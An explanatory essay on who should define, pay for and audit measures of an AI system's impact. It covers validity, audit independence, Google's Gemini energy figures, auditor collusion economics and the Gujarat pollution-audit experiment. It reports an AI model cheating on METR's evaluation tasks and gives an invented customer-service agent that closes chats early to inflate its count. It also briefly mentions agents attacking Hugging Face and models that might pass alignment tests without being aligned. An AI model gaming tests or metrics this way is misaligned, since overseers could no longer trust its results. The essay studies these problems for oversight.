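# Who should define and audit the measures of an AI system's impact, and may the system supply them?

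## What does it mean to measure an AI system's impact, and who takes part?

Measuring an AI system's impact means estimating the difference it makes to people, organisations or the environment, compared with what would have happened without it. Developers publish many such figures, such as the hours a tool saves or the number of complaints it settles, and customers and regulators act on them. Someone has to choose what to count, gather the data and judge the result. Often the company that built the system does this, and the system itself may do some of the work.

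### Impact, capability and risk

Capability is what a system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates having an ability (competence) from showing it on a given occasion (performance), and a test can record only performance. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, make a related point about benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks developers use to compare their models. Anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence of ability already assumes some theory of what it means to be able to do the task.

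An AI system's impact is what actually changes once people use it, whereas its risk depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable systems. It sorts the risks into four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

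Capability is a poor guide to impact. Models with similar capability scores can behave differently towards their users and so lead to different outcomes, according to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026). *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases of a gap between test results and usefulness. One is the Epic Sepsis model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model did well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of patients. Even these figures measure only the model's accuracy on real wards. Its impact depends on whether patients fared better or worse than they would have without it.

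That comparison is the hard part, because nobody can observe the same patient living through the same week twice. Mondal and Bhardwaj define usefulness as U = C(after) − C(before), where C is a list of indicators of what a person can do, such as the quality of their decisions or how much they retain. They let C(before) mean either the person's ability before they ever used the system or their unaided ability at the same moment. This choice can determine whether the result is a gain or a loss. A programmer who finishes today's task faster with an assistant than without it shows a gain over their unaided ability at that moment. But if a year of relying on the assistant has weakened their skills, a test without it will show a loss compared with their ability before they first used it.

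Comparing outcomes before and after a system is introduced also credits the system with everything else that changed in the meantime. Researchers avoid this with a randomised trial, which gives the system to some people and withholds it from others by chance, so that the second group shows what would have happened without it. But trial results go out of date quickly. A new model that predicts better than the one in the trial is right in some cases where the old one was wrong, and there is little data on how a correct prediction affects the outcome in those cases. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) therefore estimates a range for the new model's impact. The method checks the new model's predictions against the correct answers from the old trial, and uses whether each prediction is right to infer the direction in which the outcome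 would move.

### Six steps, and who could take each

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI resembles measuring democracy or ideology, because the concept is abstract, people disagree about what it means, and researchers can measure it only indirectly, through things they can observe. They borrow a scheme from political science that runs from a broad concept to an explicit definition, then to instruments, then to measurements. For claims about impact, it helps to split the measurement stage in two and add what happens to the number afterwards, which gives six steps: say what is of interest, choose a metric (a rule that turns observations into a number), collect data, score them, compare the result with a threshold, and publish.

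In an invented case, a broadband company buys a customer-service agent from an AI developer. The agent chats with customers who complain, can issue refunds and book engineers, and closes each complaint when it judges the matter finished. Every month it reports how many complaints it has resolved, and the developer puts the figure in its sales material.

Using the word "resolved" already involves a choice about what to measure. The broadband company may care about the cost of its call centre, the customers about whether their connection works, and a telecoms regulator about whether elderly customers give up halfway. Any of them could write the definition, and so could a hired evaluator, a consumer group or, if asked, the agent itself. Most likely the developer's product team has already done it, perhaps without noticing, by building a "resolved" status into the software. Wallach and colleagues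 argue for keeping the definition separate from the engineering, because people who can't read a scoring script can still object to a definition. In their example, a count of text that demeans social groups, members of those groups might point out that the list of patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

Someone then has to choose a metric to represent the definition. The easiest to collect is the number of complaints the agent has closed. Another counts the customers who do not come back about the same fault, and a third relies on asking customers directly. The developer will usually choose, since it knows what the software can log, though a hired evaluator might insist on a different metric. A legislature can also make the choice for them. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools on a specific bias metric. Bogen (2025), in *Making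 Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, considers this approach excellent for comparing organisations but poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination.

The most readily available data are the agent's own logs, but these come from the evaluated party, since the AI system writes them and the developer stores them. There are other sources. The broadband company has phone records and cancellations, customers keep their own emails, an independent body could ring a sample of customers, and a regulator could demand files. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, distinguish the integrity of a record from its coverage. The agent's log may be unaltered and still contain nothing about the people who abandoned the chat and phoned instead. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to include a note of whether the observation finished, which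 population it came from and what it left out. Data collection also involves setting up a comparison group by sending a random share of complaints to human staff, which no outsider can do without the broadband company's help.

Scoring means deciding, case by case, whether the rule applies. If the metric is whether the fault went away, somebody has to read transcripts and follow-up records. The agent can grade its own chats, or the developer can have another AI model grade them (an AI judge). A hired firm or a regulator could use trained readers, and customers could answer for themselves. These scorers will not agree. Wallach and colleagues note that, in scoring demeaning text, linguists bring expertise, members of the groups concerned bring experience, and crowdworkers mainly offer low cost. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* warns that the choice of AI judge, the rating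 procedure and ambiguity in interpretation can each change the result.

A count of resolved complaints means little until someone compares it with a threshold, such as a contract term, a regulator's minimum or the human staff's record. Anyone who sets the threshold after seeing the count can make almost any AI agent pass. The agent can safely do the arithmetic if someone can check it. Deciding how many unresolved complaints are tolerable takes judgement, and the customers whose complaints go unresolved have some claim to a say in that decision.

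The last step is publication. The developer can print the figure in a brochure, an evaluator or regulator can issue a report, and customers can describe their experiences on a forum. Hiring an outside auditor does not settle who controls this step. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a maker of hiring software. They say the company stood between the hired auditor and the public, which made the reporting worse.

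A party can also work on several steps without having authority over any. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the power to set an evaluation's rules (what counts as harm, which metrics and scorers to use) from supplying tasks, data or languages within rules that others have set. In 2025, several governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Kenya's institute built new tasks and translated and annotated data in Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no documented case of Kenya running the models.

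### Validity and Goodhart's law

Even if the agent reports exactly how many complaints it closed each month, the claim that it solved customers' problems may be false. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what people take it to capture, and accurate counting does not guarantee it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem in self-driving cars. A reporting system can record every crash and every disengagement (a moment when automated driving stops and a human takes over) without error, but a lower count does not show that one company's cars are safer until someone has established how the count relates to safety.

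Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about validity, and the complaints figure could fail on any of them. Face validity is whether the measure looks reasonable, and content validity is whether it covers the important parts of the concept, including the customers who gave up. The figure has convergent validity if it agrees with a sound measure of the same thing, such as a customer survey, and discriminant validity if it does not merely follow something else, such as how short the chats are. It has predictive validity if a better figure is followed by fewer cancellations, and hypothesis validity if it fits what people already know, for instance that faults during a storm take longer to fix. Consequential validity concerns the effects of the measuring itself. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) applies this last idea to AI tools in use by asking whether they create value or shift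 the burden, as the agent would if customers had to write in three times to get one fault fixed.

A measure can also lose its validity over time. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people use it as a target. Mondal and Bhardwaj use it to explain how scores on heavily used benchmarks become less useful. In the invented case, the broadband company might start paying the developer for each closed complaint. The developer then adjusts the agent to close more complaints, and the agent starts closing chats as soon as the customer pauses. The count rises and every entry in the log is true, but the count is no longer the fair stand-in it was before the payments began.

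### Evaluators, auditors and internal audit

An evaluator tests a system and reports the results, while an auditor checks claims or conduct against stated criteria and gives a conclusion. An evaluator of the customer-service agent might give it a set of complaints and record how it handles them. An auditor would check whether the records support the developer's published figure under the stated definition. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes nearly the same distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence. He finds it odd that *Frontier AI Auditing* and other well-known papers combine the two, since they require different skills and he expects most of the relevant facts to come from the companies anyway. In that paper, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify a company's claims, evaluate its systems and practices, and define their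 own metrics where the company's are inadequate. Buck's division is simpler, but it leaves the analyst dependent on whoever produced the facts.

Older industries set stricter conditions for what counts as an audit. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, take three from aerospace: the auditor is independent and external, the process is standardized and traceable, and the tests match the level of the fault, so a fault in the whole system requires a test of the whole system. They reviewed 58 documents on auditing how AI systems fit together with their surroundings and found large gaps between those documents and the aerospace conditions. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed an auditing method rather than applying an existing one.

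Internal audit is a company's check on itself, done by people independent of the work they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a function that reports directly to the board and provides assurance, meaning evidence-backed statements that the company's governance, risk management and controls work. Internal auditors have access to information that outsiders rarely see. But Raji and colleagues stress that such auditors tend to work from the company's own principles and legal exposure, and can miss what matters to the people the system affects.

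Audits are usually described as first-party, second-party or third-party. As Raji and colleagues define these terms, a company performs a first-party audit on its own products. The other party to a contract performs a second-party audit, as when the broadband company checks the agent it has bought. A supposedly independent body engaged for the purpose performs a third-party audit. Other papers use the same terms differently, including *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

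| Who does the checking | Raji and colleagues | *Pragmatic auditing* | *Addressing the regulatory gap* | *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another team at the developer | First-party | Second-party | First-party | Internal |
| A firm that the developer hires | Third-party | Third-party | Second-party | External |
| A newspaper or non-profit with no contract | Oversight, but not conventionally an audit | Black-box audit | Third-party | Third-party |

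When a developer announces a "third-party audit", the auditor may be a consultancy it pays or a body with which it has no dealings. Readers can judge the auditor's independence more safely by asking who chose the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see and who decides what is published.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Professional auditors have long distinguished two kinds of independence. *Updating Government Auditing Standards*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), calls them independence of mind and independence in appearance. Independence of mind, also called independence in fact, means that nothing actually biases the auditor's judgement. Independence in appearance means that an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect that something does. In GAO's example, an auditor enrolled in a federal loan programme should not audit that programme, however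 honest they are. Accountants can test such cases using the *Code of Ethics 2026* of ICAEW, a British accountancy institute, which has members consider how a "reasonable and informed third party" would see the matter.

An evaluator can look more or less independent than they are. A consultant paid by the developer may assess the customer-service agent honestly, yet nobody may believe the verdict. A university team with no ties to the developer looks independent, but if it has only the agent's own log, the agent and its developer have shaped the finding before the team begins. Bogen describes a related problem, that the people with the most freedom to speak often lack the access they would need to check anything in depth.

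An AI audit can lack independence because the auditor and the system share components, a problem the accountants' codes did not cover. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit on who controls the auditor, whether the auditor and the system share components that would fail together, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence unnoticed. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose a regulator appoints and pays a firm to audit the customer-service agent, and the firm uses the agent's own underlying AI model to read the transcripts. The firm does well on control but badly on shared components, because a misunderstanding that leads the agent to close a complaint too early may also lead the model reading the transcripts to approve the closure. The audit therefore gets a bad grade overall. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a good grade does not make up for examining the wrong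 thing.

The first question is who should do each job, from defining "resolved" to deciding whether to publish, given that the developer has the access, outsiders have more credibility, and customers bear the consequences. The second is which of these jobs the AI system may do. Letting it record when a chat ended requires very little trust, but letting it decide what counts as a resolved complaint, and then whether it has resolved one, requires much more.

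## Who should decide which measures count?

The choice of metric can determine a result before anyone collects data. In 2025 Google published two figures for the energy used by one prompt to its Gemini assistant, one more than twice the other. In 2026 an outside research group tested an OpenAI model and got three very different scores, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated.

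### The energy behind a Gemini prompt

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), who work at Google, measured the power the company's own machines drew. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, they reported that the median text prompt to Gemini uses 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television. They also calculated a narrower measure, following the approach they saw in most earlier studies, and got 0.10 watt-hours.

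The narrow figure covers only the accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model, and only in the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. Across all the data centres, the same chips used 0.14 Wh. The processors and memory around them added 0.06 Wh, idle machines kept in reserve 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other building overheads another 0.02 Wh. So 0.04 Wh of the gap comes from picking the best sites, and the other 0.10 Wh comes from leaving out equipment. In this case the developer chose the less flattering of the two measures, and Google Cloud called the narrow one "an optimistic scenario at best" in its announcement.

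Google's other choices favored the company. Shaolei Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, two researchers whose earlier estimates Google cites, objected to its treatment of water and carbon and its use of a median, according to PC Gamer's *'They’re just hiding the critical information'*.

Google reported that each prompt consumes 0.26 millilitres of water, or five drops. This figure includes the water used to cool data centres but not the water consumed by the power plants that supply them. According to VU Amsterdam's *AI's hidden carbon and water footprint* (2025), Google said it excluded the power plants because it does not fully control their water use. De Vries-Gao replied that Google's demand for electricity causes that water use, and that companies already have to report the carbon emissions of the electricity they buy. Google's own carbon figure includes emissions from power plants, even though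 its water figure excludes the water they consume.

The commentator Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, complained that press coverage of these objections gave no number. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (De Vries-Gao, 2025) allows a rough estimate. It found that Meta was the only company in its sample to report the water used in generating its electricity, at 3.92 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a Gemini prompt would use about another 0.9 millilitres, bringing the total to roughly 24 drops instead of five. Power plants vary widely in how much water they need, so Meta's rate is only a guide. But it suggests that the critics are right about a large omission, and that the total is still far below the 50 millilitres from Ren's research with which Google compared its figure.

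Google calculated its carbon emissions with a market-based factor, which gives a company credit for the clean energy it buys. In 2024 that factor was 94 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. The location-based factor, which reflects the grids that actually supply the data centres, was 345 grams. Using it would raise Google's figure of 0.03 grams per prompt to about 0.09 grams. Google also reported that emissions from the electricity behind a prompt fell 47-fold in a year, but with location-based factors the fall would be about 35-fold. Meta publishes both kinds of figure for training Llama 3.3. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) gives them as 11,390 tonnes location-based and effectively zero market-based.

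The published figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt is a median. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose this method because a few very demanding prompts would pull up an ordinary average. The median is sensible for describing a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts will probably give too low a total. Ren and de Vries-Gao also objected that Google had compared its median with their averages.

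Such choices explain much of the disagreement about AI's energy use. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates and found that figures for a single chatbot answer differ by two orders of magnitude, mostly because researchers count different parts of the system and different units of work. Bahi's reference values are 0.34 Wh for a short answer and 150 Wh for one task given to a coding agent. Five independent estimates for the default versions of widely used chatbots agree within a factor of 1.8. To make estimates comparable, Bahi scales them to cover the same parts of the system, but the multiplier for chip-only figures comes from Google's own measurements, so even a neutral measure depends partly on what a developer has disclosed.

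### A capability score under three rules

METR (2026), a non-profit research group that tests AI models, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It is not how long the model can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. The model cheated on some tasks, so METR had to decide how to score those attempts.

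METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. When it counted them as successes, the estimate passed 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest figure puts the model about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and that the highest is nearly seven full-time working weeks.

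When a model passes a task by cheating, the result doesn't show whether it could have passed honestly. Scoring the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, and scoring it as a success may overstate it. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust.

METR was measuring capability, so none of the three figures shows how much time the model saves anyone or what harm it does. Having METR, an outsider, do the measuring instead of the developer did not remove the problem of choosing a rule.

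### Developers or auditors

Developers can argue that they should choose the measures because they know the systems best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, says that internal teams know their systems deeply and that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but do not replace them. The Forum is mainly concerned with severe risks such as help with biological weapons. In the process it describes, internal teams carry out the main assessments and developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders, though it doesn't claim that developers alone should pick the tests. Google's energy paper gives this view some support, because outsiders could not measure the company's idle machines and many had left idle machines out of their estimates.

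Developers have a stake in which measures count. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, accept that companies' self-evaluations are often sophisticated and open, but argue that a company still can't credibly grade its own work. Some of them work for Forum AI, which builds independent evaluations, so they have an interest too. The Frontier Model Forum's partial reply is that outsiders can test a model with methods they choose, as well as confirm what the developer did. Even within the developer's framework, they can ask whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology. This addresses biased methods better than biased selection, since the developer still decides which questions to put to outsiders.

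Brundage and colleagues would give auditors more of the choice, letting them set their own metrics and criteria and widen the scope of their work when something new came up. For example, Google's water figure is calculated correctly within the boundary Google chose, which leaves out water used at power plants. An auditor who could only check the calculation would have to approve the figure, but one who could set the criteria could ask for that water to be included.

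But if every auditor picks its own measures, nobody can easily compare two companies. The Frontier Model Forum reports that this already happens, because there are no technical standards for testing advanced capabilities. A private auditor that decides what counts as a harm is also making a political decision that nobody elected it to make. Brundage and colleagues would limit the auditor's freedom by requiring a standardised process and having auditors judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies. Companies could correct factual errors, and a non-profit body whose standards need government approval would oversee the auditors. Those limits should work well where good standards exist, but much of AI safety lacks them, so auditors there would have to rely on their own judgement.

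### Legislatures and the people affected

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose instead that lawmakers decide which AI systems need independent checking. Lawmakers would consider how severe and reversible the possible harm is, how much the system does on its own, how vulnerable the people affected are, and whether those people can contest its decisions. Independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed to check AI systems against set criteria, would then apply those criteria but would not decide which risks call for regulation. The same AI model might need an IVO's check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

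American states already divide the work differently. Under a Connecticut law of May 2026, the state sets the risk standards that selected IVOs use to assess AI systems. California's law of September 2026 asks organisations that want to become IVOs to show that they have their own documented evaluation methods, which seems to give them more choice of measures.

Goldfarb and colleagues argue that regulators rarely have the specialist knowledge to design evaluation criteria. Legislatures can also choose measures too narrowly. Kalkar and colleagues complain that current laws and bills focus on catastrophic risks at a few leading developers and pay little attention to everyday harms from AI tools in use. A metric written into law, such as New York City's bias measure for hiring tools, can also be hard to change.

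A defender of public bodies can answer that lawmakers need only name the harms and can leave the technical measures to specialists. That works only when choosing a measure doesn't also decide which harms are counted, and sometimes it does. For example, the choice to include or exclude water used by power plants determines whether the figure covers the people who share a river with a plant, even though it looks like an accounting detail.

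Those people also have a claim to decide. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders receive the benefits and bear the risks of AI systems but have little ability to scrutinise or contest the outcomes. They might choose quite different measures. PC Gamer notes that companies have built many data centres in very dry places. Somebody living near one would probably want to know how many litres it takes from the local supply in a dry summer, which they couldn't work out from the number of drops per prompt. De Vries-Gao found that Google publishes direct water use for individual data centres, but that no company in his sample separated AI from its other computing. A neighbour could therefore look up the site's total but not AI's share of it.

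Lack of expertise is again the usual objection to this. It is a good reason not to let untrained people score medical answers, but a weaker reason to keep patients out of deciding what the scoring should cover. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that crowdsourced raters do badly on tasks that need specialist knowledge. For example, when judging an AI system's answer to a medical question, a novice may notice its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it recognises an emergency.

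The research that Goldfarb and colleagues cite suggests a limit to expert authority. It finds expert intuition reliable where a field has regular patterns and experts get enough feedback to learn them. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on how much a town's water should count against cheaper computing. When their experts disagree "at a deep level", Goldfarb and colleagues consult a larger group of experts and, if that fails, take a majority vote. But when the disagreement is about values, it is hard to see why only experts should vote.

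Many people may not want to decide which measures count, though. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 56% of Americans said they would trust independent subject experts to develop guardrails for AI. The people affected also want different things. Gemini's users benefit from cheap prompts, whereas a data centre's neighbours may care more about its water use, so someone would still have to decide whose measure takes priority.

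### Publishing evidence before auditing

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of this debate has started in the wrong place. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which concerns the risk that people lose control of AI systems, she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on tests of alignment, meaning whether their models behave as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Most of the companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions.

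Cotra concludes that more and better evidence is the greatest need, and that verifying today's claims matters less. She thinks outside investigators should work like scientists by forming hypotheses about the risk, testing them in several ways, and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Companies would then learn what their competitors do in enough detail to try it themselves, and scientists outside the industry could help set standards. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator had done a good job, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra also wants shared industry-wide standards, including internationally, but thinks better evidence has to come first.

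METR has long described its own work in similar terms. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR's top priority is the science of evaluations and that it never meant to claim it had audited anything.

Brundage and colleagues also want trustworthy outside scrutiny but doubt that it can rely so heavily on publication. They argue that many details about security and safety are legitimately confidential and that the public needs experts to interpret the rest. Cotra accepts that companies will need to redact some material. After studying an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, METR's investigators publicly described their methods but withheld their prompts and code. How far Cotra's approach can replace confidential auditing therefore depends on how much of the decisive evidence investigators can safely publish.

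The cases above give Cotra's approach some support, since neither required everyone to agree on the right measure first. Google published the parts of its energy figure and both carbon factors, so a critic can recalculate the result without Google's agreement. METR published all three time horizons, so a reader who dislikes its standard rule can see what difference the rule makes.

### Expertise, interest and a young science

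One disagreement underlying these positions is whether expertise is worth a conflict of interest. The people who best understand a system usually work for its developer, and disinterested outsiders usually know much less. Auditors with deep access to a company's systems can learn some of what the developer knows, such as where the idle machines are or how a test works, which weakens the developer's claim to choose the measures. But access does not settle disagreements about values, so it strengthens the auditors' claim to choose the method more than their claim to choose which harms matter.

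The other disagreement is about when to set the measures. A fixed standard lets people compare companies and stops a developer from picking the measure after seeing the result. But it also gives developers a fixed target, which may be the wrong one in a young field. METR applied its standing rule for cheating but didn't trust the resulting number. Goldfarb and colleagues try to combine consistency with flexibility by keeping about 65% of their test questions stable and replacing the rest as a field changes. They publish their standards but keep the questions secret so that developers can't train for them, though this gives up some of the openness Cotra wants.

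The right balance probably differs by measure. Engineers already know how to meter electricity, and most of the argument about Google's figure is over which parts to include. A public body could reasonably require every developer to report those parts separately, with both carbon factors and the water used at power plants, and let readers combine them. Nobody could yet write an equally good list for the risk of losing control of an AI system. A legislature that fixed a single metric for that risk now would be relying on methods that the people developing them do not consider settled.

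## Does it matter who pays and appoints the auditor?

Even when everyone accepts a measure, the person applying it may have a reason to skew the result. An auditor, for example, may want the client to hire them again next year. Economists have worked out when auditors are likely to give in to this incentive, and have tested a remedy on real auditors.

### The price of an auditor's silence

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, set out the problem in a working paper that became a journal article in 1986. His model has three parties. A principal wants some work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor reports on the agent to the principal. (In economics an agent is anyone who acts for someone else, so the word does not mean an AI agent here.)

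In Tirole's model, an agent's output depends on effort and on how favourable conditions are, but the principal sees only the output. A supervisor sometimes finds proof of the conditions, and can hide that proof but cannot forge it. When conditions are good and the principal doesn't know it, the agent can slack and blame the conditions, so the agent will pay the supervisor to report finding nothing. The principal can stop this by paying the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the agent would pay for silence, or can write a contract under which the agent gains less from the principal's ignorance. Both options cost money. Tirole concluded that such coalitions can considerably reduce both the effort supervisors make and the information that reaches the top.

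A simplified version, with a chance of exposure added, shows when collusion pays. Let G be what the audited party gains from silence, and k the share of each pound it hands over that is actually worth something to the auditor, since secret payments are awkward to make and to spend. Let b be the auditor's bonus for reporting the truth, p the chance that someone exposes a false report, and L what the auditor would then lose. The auditor will not stay silent for less than b + pL, and the audited party can offer at most kG. Collusion pays when

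kG > b + pL.

In the invented case of the customer-service agent, the broadband company is the principal, the developer is the party under audit, and the hired auditor is the supervisor. Suppose the developer earns £100,000 more if the auditor overlooks complaints that the software closed too early. Each pound the developer passes on is worth 80p to the auditor, so it can offer a bribe worth up to £80,000. The auditor gets no bonus for honesty. If it stays silent, it has a 5% chance of being exposed and losing £400,000 of future income, which is an expected cost of £20,000. The bribe can more than cover that, so the two can agree a deal. If the risk of exposure rises to 25%, the expected cost rises to £100,000, which is more than the developer can offer.

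A bonus for honesty, more frequent checks or a larger loss for auditors who are caught would each raise the price of a bribe. The loss depends partly on what the auditor normally earns, because an auditor who barely covers costs loses little from a ban.

When the client picks the auditor each year, the prospect of next year's contract can influence the auditor as a bribe would. The client never has to ask for anything, and because the contract is legal and needs no hiding, k is close to one.

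### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest experimental evidence is *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a two-year study conducted with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996, Gujarat's High Court introduced a scheme that required factories with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit. In the part the researchers studied, each factory chose and paid a private audit firm.

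The court had anticipated conflicts of interest. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. These safeguards had little effect. Among plants that reported the price, an audit cost about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

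The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. They assigned an auditor to each treatment plant at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same points, typically about ten days later. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, giving 52,500 rupees per audit to the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

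Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at some of the control plants, purely for research. Auditors had reported that 7% of the control plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with fewer than a fifth of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

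The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors at treatment plants still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just under the limit. Of the 34 firms active in 2010, 15 worked under both sets of rules at once. Firms in that position were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a treatment plant than at a plant under the old rules, which suggests that the scheme did not simply attract more honest firms.

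About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at treatment plants than at control plants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

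The way the regulator used penalties probably explains the pattern. It threatened closure or had a plant's utilities cut off in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was above the limit but less than 1.5 times it, and in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour where plants expected a serious penalty. So an honest AI audit might change very little if no regulator, customer or insurer acts on it.

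### How far the result carries

The changes were introduced together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed, but there are some hints. Reported pollution at treatment plants jumped when pay for accuracy began, and auditors seemed to report more accurately at control plants after a back-check there. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could accept higher pay and keep misreporting, and back-checks would do little if plants could still reward lenient auditors by rehiring them. In the inequality, assignment and central payment stopped plants from using the contract as a bribe, back-checks raised p, the better fee may have raised L, and pay for accuracy raised b.

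The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment did not test whether an industry that funds a pool would pressure the people who run it. It also lasted only two years, and back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

A larger difficulty is that AI evaluations lack an agreed measure like the one for pollution. A back-checker can sample the same chimney with the same equipment, and a systematic gap points to carelessness or dishonesty. But METR's three very different time horizons for one OpenAI model were all honest results. If a back-checker of AI evaluations preferred a different measurement rule, a large gap would not be evidence about the evaluator's honesty, and paying for accuracy would reward agreement with the back-checker. Back-checks should work best for narrow tasks, such as drawing a fresh sample of the customer-service agent's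 closed complaints and scoring them under the same written definition.

### Enron and its auditor

Finance has dealt with this problem more, but it has no experiment as clean. The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud.

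Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up a non-profit board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. It also introduced a cooling-off period, under which a firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, wanted to require companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the requirement.

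The reforms made exposure more likely and more damaging and removed the consulting fees, but the audited company still paid for its own audit. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

Credit ratings worked the same way. Kalkar and colleagues write that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities could try another agency. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the inequality predicts.

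### Four ways to pay for an AI evaluation

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to hire and pay the evaluator. The money is available now, and the contract can settle access at the same time. But this arrangement failed in Gujarat. A large audit firm with many clients depends less on each one and has a reputation to protect, and Duflo and colleagues accept that a concentrated market gives better incentives. They add that American experience suggests these incentives are not enough without oversight. AI evaluators tend to be small, and Koivula and Tlaie worry that some will come to depend on regular work from a single company. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, following the rule that Congress made after Enron. That would reduce the conflict of interest from selling other services, but the developer would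 still pay the evaluator's fee.

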